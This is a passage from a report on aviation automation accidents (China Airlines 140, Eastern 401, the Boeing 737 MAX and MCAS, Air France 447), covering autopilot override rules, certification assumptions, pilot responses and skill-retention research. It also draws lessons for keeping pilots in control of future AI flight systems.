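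In 1997 the FAA asked an advisory committee to review the paragraph and align it with the European requirements (FAA, 1997). Europe's code for large aeroplanes now has a closely matching paragraph with the same number. The revised US rule took effect in 2006. AIN's *autopilot safety fears prompt airworthiness rewrite* (2006) links the rule partly to a fatal upset of a Greek government Falcon 900B business jet in 1999, which followed a failure in the system that gives the controls their feel. AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006) describes another upset that injured four people in the cabin. Professional crews learn that either a person or the autopilot should fly, never both. Yet in each case that the researchers and US accident investigators studied, the pilots had grabbed the controls while the autopilot was engaged.

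The current text in the eCFR includes several provisions that bear on flight 140:

| Provision | Relevance to flight 140 |
|---|---|
| Each pilot has a quick disengagement control | The crew had one but used it late |
| Disengagement under normal conditions causes at most a minor disturbance | Limits the jolt, but the danger at Nagoya developed over several seconds |
| The design minimises confusion, and displays show the current mode | The captain saw the mode but the crew could not leave it |
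| A visual and auditory warning follows autopilot disengagement | Would not reveal that an autopilot is still engaged |
| Force on the flight controls does not create a potential hazard | Directly covers the conflict over the tailplane |

The provision on force is the one that addresses the accident. It lets the designer choose the method, such as making the autopilot disconnect, stopping it from trimming against the pilot, or keeping the conflict safe in some other way. A system like flight 140's would have great difficulty meeting the provision, because an ordinary attempt to push the nose down could create a severe imbalance within 20 seconds.

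The limits on the jolt at disengagement are less decisive. The rule defines a minor disturbance as one that does not significantly reduce safety margins and is easy for the crew to handle. Under rare or abnormal conditions it allows a "significant" disturbance, which may cause non-fatal injuries, provided recovery does not demand exceptional skill, alertness or strength. At Nagoya the first officer was already pushing when he disengaged the autopilots, and the nose briefly went down. A certification test that measured only sudden movement at that moment could have missed the imbalance. The test would need to continue until the pilot had relaxed the push or added thrust.

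The rule applies the same principle to the autothrottle. Pilots must be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force, and doing so must not create a potential hazard. The FAA describes a 1993 Air France Boeing 747 flight on which the automation began a go-around near the end of the approach to Tahiti. The pilot held the thrust levers back and landed, but one lever slipped from his grasp and advanced to full thrust. The aircraft veered off the runway and stopped in a lagoon, with four minor injuries. As on flight 1951, the danger came when a pilot let go, so an assessment that covered only the time when a hand was on the levers would have missed it.

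#### Force and alerts

The FAA's guidance to the rule recommends that the autopilot disengage when a pilot applies a force that shows an intention to overpower it, but not after a gentle bump, such as from a pilot getting into or out of a seat. *SE032*, an industry safety recommendation on autopilot design, similarly calls for autopilots to give way to significant manual force. It also recommends alerting the crew when the aircraft's response differs significantly from what the autopilot was commanded to do. On flight 140, such an alert could have appeared within seconds, because the autopilots were in a climbing mode while the aircraft was flying level or descending.

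After the accident, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994) made three recommendations to the FAA: immediate training on the hazard, automatic disconnection of the autopilot under a specified force at any height and in any mode, and a clear alert whenever the tailplane was moving. The present rule covers the second in general terms. It does not explicitly require an alert to a moving tailplane, so the evidence for adequate warning depends on how a manufacturer satisfies the broader provision on confusion.

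### When a nudge is enough

Making an autopilot easier to overpower raises the risk that a pilot will override it by accident. On the night of 29 December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011, were flying on autopilot at 2,000 ft near Miami while they investigated a landing-gear light that had not come on. US investigators concluded that someone had probably pressed lightly on a control column and released the altitude-hold function without noticing. The rest of the autopilot stayed engaged, and the aircraft began a gentle descent. A brief chime sounded when it left the selected altitude, but nobody responded. About a minute and a half later the aircraft crashed in the Everglades, and about 100 of the 176 people on board died.

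The two accidents show the limits on how much force a designer should require to disengage an autopilot function by moving the controls. If the threshold is too low, a knee or an elbow can switch off a function the crew is relying on. If it is too high, or if no amount of force will disconnect the autopilot, as in the A300's go-around mode, a pilot may struggle against the system without switching it off. Designers have a reason to make disconnection harder close to the ground, where doing it by accident is especially dangerous, but a pilot there also has the least time to discover that pushing on the controls has not disconnected the autopilot.

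Duration, as well as force, can distinguish a deliberate action from an accidental one. A nudge is usually brief, whereas the first officer at Nagoya pushed for half a minute. A designer could have the autopilot sound an alert as soon as a pilot opposes it and disengage if the opposition continues. At the A300's automatic trim speed, a two-second delay would let the tailplane move about 0.7°, compared with 7° on flight 140. Another option is to stop the automatic trim as soon as a pilot pushes against the autopilot. The pilot would still have to overcome the autopilot, but the imbalance from the tailplane would not keep growing.

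A low threshold for disengaging the autopilot is easier to justify if the warning is unmistakable. If flight 401's crew had received a clear alert that altitude hold was off, they would have had minutes to restore it. At Nagoya, an alert that the tailplane was moving would have left the crew much less time, because the tailplane reached its final position in 19 seconds. This favours a design that errs toward giving the pilot control and announces the change loudly, at least where the aircraft is stable enough for the crew to take over. Carmakers face a similar choice in deciding how hard a driver must turn the steering wheel to disengage automated steering.

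For an AI system that commands the autopilot, the threshold should also cover engagement. The autopilots on flight 140 engaged when the first officer was already holding the elevators 3.5° nose-down, so they were in conflict with him from the first second. In EASA's example, an AI system in charge of altitude is allowed to engage the autopilot. If it could do so while a pilot was pushing on the column, it could create the same conflict without either pilot touching a switch. A simple interlock could block engagement until the pilot relaxed the force, and could require the pilot's consent before the AI system tried again.

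## The Boeing 737 MAX and commands outside the autopilot

Switching off the autopilots on China Airlines flight 140 at least stopped the tailplane from moving, but on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 it could allow the tailplane to start moving, because one automatic function moved it only when the autopilot was off. That function played a central part in two accidents. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. The function was software that followed fixed rules and contained no machine learning.

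### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and their housings were redesigned. In Boeing's tests, the new engines and housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019) says Boeing responded with aerodynamic changes and a new software function, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the tailplane. It activated when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed.

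The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. The final report on the Lion Air accident, published in 2019 by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), explains that each flight control computer read the sensor on its own side, and only one computer ran MCAS at a time. A single faulty sensor could therefore trigger MCAS.

Two uncorrected MCAS activations could move the tailplane to its nose-down limit. Pilots read the tailplane's position in units of one degree, with zero as that limit. The first activation on flight 610 moved it from 6.1 to 3.8 units in about ten seconds, and the first on flight 302 moved it from 4.6 to 2.1 in nine. If a pilot trimmed against MCAS and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS could start again five seconds later. The KNKT traces this behaviour to an assumption that pilots would always trim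 the aircraft fully back to neutral. When they did not, the next command added to the remaining imbalance.

### Which controls could stop it

| Pilot's action | Effect on MCAS | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Disengage the autopilot | None | MCAS works only with the autopilot off |
| Pull the control column | Opposes the nose-down movement but does not stop the trimming | The force needed grows with each uncorrected activation |
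| Press the trim switch on the control wheel | Stops or reverses the trimming at once | MCAS can restart after five seconds |
| Move the cutout switches | Stops all electric trimming | Pilots must turn a trim wheel by hand |
| Extend the flaps | Makes MCAS inactive | MCAS can return when the flaps retract |
| Engage the autopilot | Makes MCAS inactive | The autopilot will not engage while a pilot pulls hard on the column |

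On the previous 737, pulling the column back interrupts any nose-down trimming. Boeing disabled this protection on the MAX while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to lower the nose when a pilot was pulling it up. Pilots who had flown the earlier model could reasonably expect that pulling back would stop the tailplane from moving.

The cutout switches were the only lasting remedy that did not require changing the flaps or engaging the autopilot. They sit behind the thrust levers and cut power to the motor that moves the tailplane, so they also disable the pilots' own electric trim. A pilot who uses them before correcting the imbalance has to correct it by hand.

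The US rule on stability systems requires that pilots be able to make an "initial counteraction" to a failure without exceptional skill or strength, either by deactivating the system or by moving the flight controls in the normal way. Because the rule specifies only the initial counteraction, it leaves a gap when a system can repeat its command. A pilot may be able to hold the aircraft level after one activation but not after three.

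### Three crews with the same fault

The day before the accident, a different crew had flown the same Lion Air aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same faulty reading. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (EAIB, 2022), from Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau, reconstructs flight 302. Together with the Indonesian and American reports, it lets readers compare how three crews responded.

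| | Lion Air, 28 October | Lion Air 610, 29 October | Ethiopian 302, 10 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor disagreement | About 20° | About 20° | Up to 59° |
| Trim switches | Countered several activations | Countered more than 20, the last few only partly | Countered the first partly and the second fully, but left the aircraft out of trim |
| Cutout switches | Used, restored, used again | Not used | Used after about 38 s, later restored |
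| Result | Landed | Crashed | Crashed |

Besides the moving tailplane, all three crews had to deal with a false stall warning from the captain's stick shaker, and with speed and altitude readings that differed between the captain's and first officer's displays. On flight 610, the bands marking "too slow" and "too fast" on the captain's display merged, so no speed appeared safe. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, but the altitude on a controller's screen almost certainly came from the aircraft itself, so it was not an independent check.

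#### The flight that landed

The crew on 28 October countered several activations with the trim switches before they noticed the pattern. The captain used the cutout switches to cut power to the electric trim, then restored it and saw the problem return almost immediately. He cut the power again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Because they had corrected the earlier activations, the tailplane was probably close to the right position when he cut the power. The KNKT's simulator tests confirmed that this procedure worked.

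After landing, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the feel of the controls. The NTSB's account of what he reported does not include the automatic trimming or the switches that had stopped it, which would have been the most useful information for the next crew.

#### Flight 610

MCAS activated when the flaps came up, about two minutes after take-off. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again, which disabled MCAS, though there is no sign that he knew why. The crew later retracted them, with no discussion on the cockpit recording, and MCAS resumed. Over the next five minutes the crew trimmed against 21 activations, about one every 15 seconds.

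The pilots' switch moved the tailplane more slowly than MCAS did, so fully reversing an activation took longer than the activation itself. In one cycle, MCAS moved the tailplane by 1.5 units in six seconds, and the captain took about eight seconds to move it back. Meanwhile, the first officer was reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which had taken him more than a minute to find. The checklist covered the disagreeing speeds but not the tailplane.

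The captain then asked the first officer to take over. In the KNKT's timeline, the captain does not explain how much he had been trimming. During the next four activations, MCAS ran for about 23 seconds in total, while the first officer held the trim switch for about ten. The tailplane moved from 5.4 units to 0.3, and the pull on his column reached 42 kg. The recording ended a minute after the first officer said he had control.

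#### Flight 302

The Ethiopian crew had better instructions. On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered a flight manual revision that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. The revision told pilots to set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight. The airline's records show it had adopted the revision.

On flight 302, the autopilot engaged on the third attempt. It responded to the same false data by lowering the nose to gain speed, and disconnected after about half a minute. MCAS activated four seconds later, when the flaps were up. The first officer, who had only 361 flying hours, suggested using the cutout switches, and the crew did so about 38 seconds after MCAS first activated.

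MCAS could no longer move the tailplane, but the tailplane was still at 2.3 units, compared with 4.6 before the first activation. Trimming at the same rate as flight 610's captain, the crew would have needed to hold the trim switch for about 12 seconds more before cutting the power. Instead, they had to pull on the columns with an average force of 43 kg for the next two and a half minutes.

The aircraft was also accelerating, because the engines remained near take-off thrust. The autothrottle had stopped receiving valid commands when the two speed readings diverged, but no explicit alert told the crew. When the first officer tried the trim wheel, he reported that it was not working. Aerodynamic load is the likely explanation. For a given tailplane and elevator position, the load increases roughly with the square of speed. The aircraft was flying at about 267 knots when MCAS first activated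 and at least 340 when he tried the wheel, so the load would have grown by about 60%:

(340 / 267)² ≈ 1.6.

The crew eventually restored power to the trim motor, perhaps to use electric trim or the autopilot, which cannot engage when the switches are at cutout. The autopilot did not engage, and they pressed the trim switch only briefly. About five seconds after the last press, MCAS moved the tailplane from 2.3 units to 1.0, and the aircraft dived. Holding the trim switch could have blocked MCAS and might have restored the balance, although the motor may have worked more slowly under such a load.

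### How quickly Boeing expected pilots to respond

Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the force on the column, and would immediately act to remove the force. If the trimming continued, Boeing assumed they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the memorised procedure, which includes the cutout switches. FAA guidance supported this approach, stating that such forces "are not considered to exist for any significant duration".

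Those signs were less clear than Boeing assumed. A turning trim wheel is normal on a 737 shortly after take-off, because the speed trim system also moves the tailplane when the autopilot is off. In its analysis, Boeing expected pilots to recognise continuous trimming as a runaway, but MCAS stopped after at most about ten seconds and then started again.

The NTSB says Boeing assumed pilots would take "immediate" action, but gives no figure in seconds. The two crews' times can be roughly compared with the three-second delay the FAA uses in tests of autopilot failures, but the crews' times start earlier, when MCAS began to move the tailplane.

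| Response | Time |
|---|---|
| FAA delay in autopilot tests | 3 s after recognition |
| Flight 610, first nose-up trim | 11 s |
| Flight 302, first nose-up trim | 12 to 14 s |
| Flight 302, cutout switches | About 38 s |
| Flight 610, cutout switches | Never |

A delay of this length greatly increased what the pilots had to correct. At the rate recorded on flight 302, MCAS moved the tailplane by about 0.8 units in three seconds and 2.5 units in a full nine-second activation, so a pilot who responded only at the end had about three times as much to undo as one who responded after three seconds.

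But slow reactions are only part of the explanation. When MCAS resumed on flight 610, the crew interrupted each of the 21 activations within about six seconds, and many within four. That was almost as fast as anyone could ask, but their remedy lasted only five seconds. To end the problem, they also had to recognise that disagreeing speeds, a stall warning and a moving tailplane had a common cause, and choose the right procedure. A safety analysis that measures only reaction time does not account for this second task.

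#### Alerts that the simulator left out

Boeing tested unwanted MCAS activation with pilots in a simulator. It moved the simulated tailplane at the rate and for the duration of an MCAS command, so the trim wheel turned, the column became heavier and the nose fell. It did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause the command, so the pilots had no stick shaker and no disagreement between speed or altitude readings. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses.

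This criticism is persuasive because the same false reading caused both the alerts and the trimming, so a crew with this fault would always have to deal with them together. When the KNKT recreated the accident flight in a simulator, the participants found the repeated activations and the radio calls distracting and had difficulty getting through the airspeed checklist.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked that safety assessments of the MAX and other large aircraft consider every alert that could accompany a failure. It also asked for better methods of checking assumptions about pilots and for displays that help pilots identify the most urgent action. An applicant for an AI system should likewise test a wrong command together with the fault that produced it, because a faulty sensor that makes the system send a wrong altitude may also corrupt the displays the pilot would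 use to notice the error.

The "AOA DISAGREE" alert should have been on every MAX but was missing from most of them. It appears when the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by at least 10° for ten seconds. A software error linked it to an optional indicator that only about a fifth of airlines had chosen, and Lion Air was not one of them. Boeing found the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020. The alert would have helped a crew or an engineer trace the fault to the sensors, but it might not have saved flight 610, because the alert's checklist called for no action and so would not have directed the pilots to the cutout switches.

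### Limits built into the redesign

Boeing announced three changes to MCAS. It now activates only if both sensors agree, it activates only once in response to a false reading, and its command is always limited so that pilots can override it with the control column.

The sensor comparison would have prevented the activations on all three flights, where the readings differed by 20° or more. With only two sensors, the software can't identify the faulty one, so it has to switch MCAS off. Switching off is acceptable for a function that aircraft seldom need, but it would be harder to accept for an AI system guiding a landing. The comparison also can't detect an error that both sensors share.

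The other two changes limit the harm if a false command gets through. Limiting MCAS to one activation would not have been enough alone, because the captain of flight 302 was already pulling on the column with about 41 kg of force after the first activation. In the KNKT's simulator tests, one participant described the column force after two full activations as "too heavy". The limit on the size of the command therefore matters most. It gives pilots a good chance of keeping the aircraft level while they diagnose the fault.

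Designers could limit an AI system's authority in a similar way. For example, they could cap the altitude change in a single command and require the pilot's agreement before the system repeats a command the pilot has cancelled. Without the second limit, a pilot could spend the flight cancelling the same wrong target, much as flight 610's captain repeatedly countered MCAS. The drawback of these limits is that an AI system may need a large or repeated command to avoid a real danger.

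#### Every channel, and a pilot who knows about it

An override has to stop a system from acting through every channel it can use, and on the MAX the autopilot's disconnect button did not stop MCAS. Engineers could test an AI system's override by disengaging the system while it uses each channel and recording what keeps moving.

An override should also leave the pilot's own controls working, but the cutout switches disabled the pilots' electric trim along with MCAS. A separate switch for automatic commands would have let the crew of flight 302 stop MCAS and then use the trim motor to rebalance the plane.

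Pilots also need to know that the function exists and how to stop it. According to Euronews (2019), the Indonesian investigation found that nobody had told the pilots of flight 610 how to respond quickly to a malfunction of MCAS. They had a working override within reach, but no instructions to use it for the problem they were seeing. The Ethiopian crew had those instructions and still lost control, so informing pilots was not enough by itself.

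### The dispute over the crews

Investigators disagree about how much weight to give the pilots' actions. The Ethiopian investigators named repeated nose-down commands from MCAS in response to false sensor data as the probable cause, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments because the Ethiopian bureau had left them out of the final report. It thought the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance, and repeated this when it published further comments in 2023. Key.Aero reports that French investigators also questioned the findings.

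The recorded facts support some of this criticism. The Ethiopian crew let the speed rise above the aircraft's limit, cut the trim motor's power while the aircraft was badly out of balance, and later restored the power contrary to the revised manual. The trim wheel would probably have been easier to turn if the crew had reduced thrust early. Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, reports that Indonesian investigators attributed the Lion Air accident to a combination of shortcomings in design and certification, maintenance problems and pilot errors.

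These errors matter for training, but they do not justify Boeing's original safety analysis, which depended on ordinary crews responding correctly amid several alarms. The NTSB wrote in 2019 that aircraft design should limit the consequences of human error. The flight on 28 October is the best evidence that a crew could cope, yet the NTSB found that even this crew's responses did not match Boeing's assumptions. The captain also switched the trim motor back on, and MCAS resumed almost at once, but he still had time to switch the motor off again.

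## Air France flight 447 and the return to manual flight

On 1 June 2009, the automation on Air France flight 447 stopped by itself at cruising altitude in light turbulence, and the pilots had full control almost at once. Less than a minute later the aircraft stalled, and it fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft was an Airbus A330 with conventional automation and no machine learning. Its pilots faced a different problem from the 737 MAX crews, who had to stop automation that kept acting.

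### From disengagement to the sea

*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructs the flight from recorders that lay on the seabed for almost two years. The captain went to rest at about 02:00, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The one flying, in the right seat, had 2,936 flying hours, and the one in the left seat had more than twice as many.

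An airliner calculates its airspeed using the pressure of oncoming air in forward-facing tubes called Pitot probes. Ice crystals probably blocked all three of the A330's probes within a few seconds, and the speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and then the autothrottle disengaged because the speed readings were inconsistent.

| Time (UTC) | Since disengagement | Event |
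|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | 0 s | Autopilot disengages; the right-hand pilot takes control |
| 02:10:10 | 5 s | Stall warning sounds for about a second |
| 02:10:16 | 11 s | Left-hand pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 02:10:36 | 31 s | Left-hand speed is valid again, at 223 kt; aircraft is at about 37,000 ft and climbing |
| 02:10:51 | 46 s | Continuous stall warning begins |
| 02:11:42 | 1 min 37 s | Captain returns; aircraft is falling at about 10,000 ft per minute |
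| 02:14:28 | 4 min 23 s | Recording ends at the sea |

The loss of speed data also changed how the aircraft responded to the pilots. On an A330, computers process sidestick movements according to a set of rules called a control law. In normal law, they keep the wing below its stalling angle even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. On flight 447, the computers switched to a version of alternate law, which lacks that protection and makes the aircraft respond more directly in roll. In pitch, the aircraft still roughly held its flight path when the pilot left the stick alone. BEA's simulation indicates that without pilot input the aircraft would have banked gradually, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little.

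Instead, the pilot pulled back. The aircraft had rolled 8° to the right in two seconds, and he corrected with large movements from side to side while also raising the nose, which reached 11° within ten seconds. The climb peaked at about 7,000 ft per minute. At that altitude an airliner has little thrust to spare, so it can climb so steeply only by giving up speed. If thrust and drag balance, the speed *v*₂ after a climb of height *h* follows from the starting speed *v*₁ and gravity *g*:

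*v*₂² = *v*₁² − 2*gh*

BEA gives 461 knots as a typical true airspeed for this aircraft in cruise. Climbing 3,000 ft from that speed leaves about 380 knots. In cruise, the wing's angle of attack was only about 1.5° below the angle that triggers the stall warning, and losing roughly 40 knots in level flight would use up that margin.

The BEA could not establish why the pilot flying kept pulling back on the sidestick. The blocked probes had made his altitude reading drop by about 330 ft, so he may have been trying to correct that. Before the failure, he had wanted to climb out of the cloud, and he may also have feared flying too fast. His colleague asked him several times to descend, but one pilot cannot easily see how the other is moving an A330 sidestick, especially at night.

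About a minute after the autopilot disengaged, the three displayed speeds agreed again, at 185 knots. The original fault had cleared, but the aircraft was now stalling with its nose high and its engines at full thrust, and the pilots flying it manually never brought it under control.

Unlike in the earlier accidents, the pilot created the deadline himself, by pulling the nose up. A blocked probe usually clears within a minute or two, and leaving the pitch alone would have been safe for at least that long. A safety analysis based only on how fast a person can respond would miss this danger, because it came from responding quickly.

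### Misleading cues in the cockpit

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. It then stopped, although the stall had worsened. The warning relies on the angle-of-attack sensors, whose readings the computers treat as invalid when all three measured speeds fall below 60 knots, which prevents false alarms. In the stall, the air met the aircraft at an angle of more than 40°, so the speed probes measured very low speeds even though the aircraft was falling fast.

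When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the stall warning started again, stopping when the nose came back up. BEA counts ten restarts in the rest of the flight, and at least twice the pilot reacted by pulling back on the stick. Recovery would have been very difficult by then, but the captain, who had just entered the cockpit, had to diagnose a stall from an alarm that sounded when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

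The flight director was misleading in another way. Its bars disappeared when the speed data failed, but the system stayed on, so they came back whenever two speed readings were similar enough. They first returned in the cruise-altitude mode. Nine seconds later they had changed to vertical speed mode with a target of 6,000 ft per minute, close to the aircraft's rate of climb at the time. At 02:10:47, four seconds before the continuous stall warning, they reappeared with a target of 1,400 ft per minute and stayed for almost a minute.

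To follow the flight director bars, the pilot would have had to hold the nose at about 12.5°, the pitch he had learned to hold if a stall warning sounded just after take-off. The BEA thinks this may have led him to trust the bars, though it can't be sure he was following them. The mode label showed the change, but nobody read it out, much as on flight 1951.

The aircraft's computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent but displayed no message about it. The central display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autothrottle and the switch to alternate law. It also showed a maximum speed without a minimum, which could have encouraged the fear of flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. BEA recommended a dedicated message for this failure, a visual stall warning to accompany the sound, and a review of whether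 the flight director should return automatically.

### How other crews coped

The BEA examined thirteen other cases in which A330s or similar A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. All thirteen aircraft stayed within safe limits of speed and angle, and apart from deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 ft. Most of the crews held a normal cruise attitude or descended a little, which gives some support to the view that pilots can handle a sudden autopilot disengagement.

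Yet none of the crews appears to have carried out the memorised procedure for unreliable airspeed, which involves switching off the flight director and setting a known pitch and thrust. Four crews did not identify the problem correctly. The manufacturer, the airline and the authorities had considered the risk under control partly because the procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far. But the crews had succeeded for a different reason, and nobody had noticed that the procedure was failing.

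On another flight, operated by the Brazilian airline TAM in 2003, both pilots pulled up when the autopilot disengaged, one of them as far as the stick would go. This makes it hard to dismiss the first pull on flight 447 as one pilot's peculiar error. Unlike the crew of flight 447, the TAM pilots acted on the stall warning. It sounded several times, and they pushed down strongly each time. Their altitude changed by less than 600 ft.

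The A330's certification, like Boeing's analysis of MCAS, had classed the failure as "major" on the assumption that pilots would first control the flight path and then diagnose the fault. BEA found that this assumption did not hold on flight 447. After the accident, EASA's test pilots assessed the failure again in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the classification. But the test pilots expected the failure, so their result is weak evidence of how a surprised crew would respond in the middle of the night.

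### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mainly with industrial plants in mind. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Both tasks become harder as the automation improves. Physical skill fades without use, and people recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often. An operator who takes over suddenly must also first work out the current state of the process, which an operator already controlling it by hand would know.

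Operators tend to take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than routine work requires, even though they have had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely intervene.

The record of the pilot who was flying flight 447 illustrates her point. In the previous six months he had logged 368 hours, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for five minutes each time, which is only a guess, he had hand-flown for less than three hours, or under 1% of the total. None of that would have been at cruising altitude.

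Defenders of automation can reply that it should be judged by the total number of accidents. If automation makes takeovers ten times rarer, but lack of practice makes pilots three times as likely to fail at each one, failed takeovers fall by 70%. This doesn't contradict Bainbridge, who did not claim that automation does more harm than good, but it does show that skill loss alone is a poor reason to remove an autopilot.

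Bainbridge accepted that simulators can help provide the missing practice, but pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen. Flight 447 suggests that pilots can also fail to recognise a fault they have practised. All three pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. The exercise took place at low altitude and without the stream of failure messages they met over the Atlantic, and they did not connect it with what was happening to them.

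### Which skills fade

Researchers can test whether skills decay as Bainbridge feared. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and removed the automation in stages. According to Inside Science, they first switched off the autopilot, so the pilots flew by hand but still followed the flight director. Next they switched off the flight director, leaving the pilots to work from their instruments, and finally everything else. Flight Safety Foundation reproduces a table showing the percentage of tasks on which a pilot made at least one significant error in speed, altitude or course.

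The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner called building and updating the mental picture this requires "flat-out intellectual work". In research from the 1970s, pilots who stopped flying similarly kept well-learned motor skills but forgot procedures and lost spatial awareness within months.

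These results correct part of Bainbridge's argument and strengthen the rest. Manual flying skills seem to last better than she expected, at least in pilots who once learned to fly well. However, the study tested only sixteen pilots, in a simulator, and they knew they were being tested. Casner and colleagues suggest that cognitive skill may depend on how actively pilots supervise the automation. If so, the loss of cognitive skill is not inevitable, and a pilot who checks each command against an independent idea of where the aircraft should go may be practising for a takeover as well as monitoring.

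Flight 447 only partly fits this pattern. The pilot's handling and understanding were both poor, but he had no experience of hand-flying at that altitude and had seldom encountered the control law the aircraft was in, so he had no well-learned skill for those conditions to retain.

### Surprise

Pilots can also have a skill and fail to use it when an event catches them unprepared. Startle is a brief physical and emotional reaction to something sudden, such as an alarm. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what is happening, which can last much longer, until the person finds a new explanation. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) propose a model that covers both in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*. On flight 447, startle may account for the pilot's first pull on the sidestick, but the crew's behavior in the minutes that followed looks more like unresolved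 surprise.

The same researchers measured the effect directly in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017). Twenty airline pilots recovered from stalls in a moving simulator that could reproduce an aircraft's behaviour beyond the stall. All had practised with predictable scenarios. Each then faced one stall they expected and one they did not, so the researchers could compare each pilot's performance in both conditions. A conference paper on the work, *The Effect of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance* (2017), reports that surprised pilots had significantly more difficulty following the recommended recovery steps.

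The finding implies that an applicant's demonstration that pilots can override an AI system will probably give too favourable a result if the pilots know a wrong command is coming. The experiment may understate the problem, since people in a simulator always expect something to go wrong.

Later research has looked for better ways to train pilots. Landman told PsyPost (2018) that her comparison of predictable training with varied, unpredictable training had given "very promising" results, because variety forces pilots to make sense of each situation. She was describing her own study before publication, so the claim carries limited weight. Landman (2023) compared two ways of practising stalls. One group brought the aircraft into the stall themselves and felt it develop, while the other started from a paused situation and had to recover immediately.

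In a surprise test afterwards, the first group pushed the nose down less aggressively but felt more time pressure. They were also somewhat better at recognising the signs of a stall, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. The paper favours letting pilots experience how a stall develops. Better recognition might be worth the extra time pressure for a crew like flight 447's, which never identified the stall, but the evidence for this improvement is still weak.

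### Training rules and their effect

Regulators have acted on several of these points. As Chen (2026) notes, EASA and the FAA included startle and surprise in their 2015 framework for training pilots to prevent and recover from upsets. The US rule on "extended envelope" training requires airline pilots to practise slow flight, unreliable airspeed, and instrument departures and arrivals by hand in a simulator. They must also recover from a full stall with an instructor's guidance. Flight 447's co-pilots had encountered stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew what to expect.

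The US rule requires simulator exercises but no minimum amount of hand-flying on passenger flights. FAA guidance from 2022 encourages airlines to give pilots opportunities for it. Casner's results suggest that hand-flying in its usual form, with the autopilot off and the flight director on, mainly exercises the skill pilots retain best. Turning off the flight director as well would give them more practice at the thinking involved, but it would also take both pilots' attention in busy airspace, so the hardest practice is safer in a simulator.

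Recent research on surprise has concentrated on methods that pilots can use to steady themselves before they diagnose a fault. Vlaskamp, Landman and other researchers interviewed ten airline pilots for *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*. For *Recovery from startle and surprise* (2025), they surveyed pilots about their use of such a method at work. Studies like these can establish whether pilots find a method usable, but establishing whether the method or the 2015 rules have made loss of control less likely would require comparing crews' performance in real or realistic emergencies.

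A pause would have been appropriate on flight 447, where the pilot had to do almost nothing at first, but harmful on a flight like China Airlines 140, where the imbalance grew every second. Pilots would therefore need to check the flight path before deciding they have time to pause.

### Handing over less at once

Designers could also make the takeover easier. In a gradual handover, the automation gives notice and keeps flying while the pilot works out what is happening, as some cars do before they return the steering to the driver. This works when the system can predict when it will reach its limits. On flight 447, the airspeed readings failed within about four seconds, too fast for useful notice once the failure had begun. But the crew had already seen the weather on radar, changed course and switched on the engine de-icing. A system could use such signs to remind pilots of the pitch and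 thrust they would need if the airspeed readings failed.

The automation could instead keep doing the tasks it still can. An autopilot that has lost airspeed could hold the wings level and the nose at a suitable pitch, because the sensors for both do not depend on the Pitot probes. BEA's simulation supports this, since the aircraft's pitch would have stayed nearly steady without the pilot's inputs.

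Flight 447 also shows how such a fallback can go wrong. When the autothrottle disengaged, it froze the engines at their current setting. The crew had just selected a lower speed, so the engines were turning at 84% of their reference speed, but level flight required about 95%. The pilot corrected this after 13 seconds. Holding the last value is a reasonable fallback only if that value is safe to keep. A reduced mode can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as Bainbridge had warned, so it would have to announce clearly what it has stopped doing.

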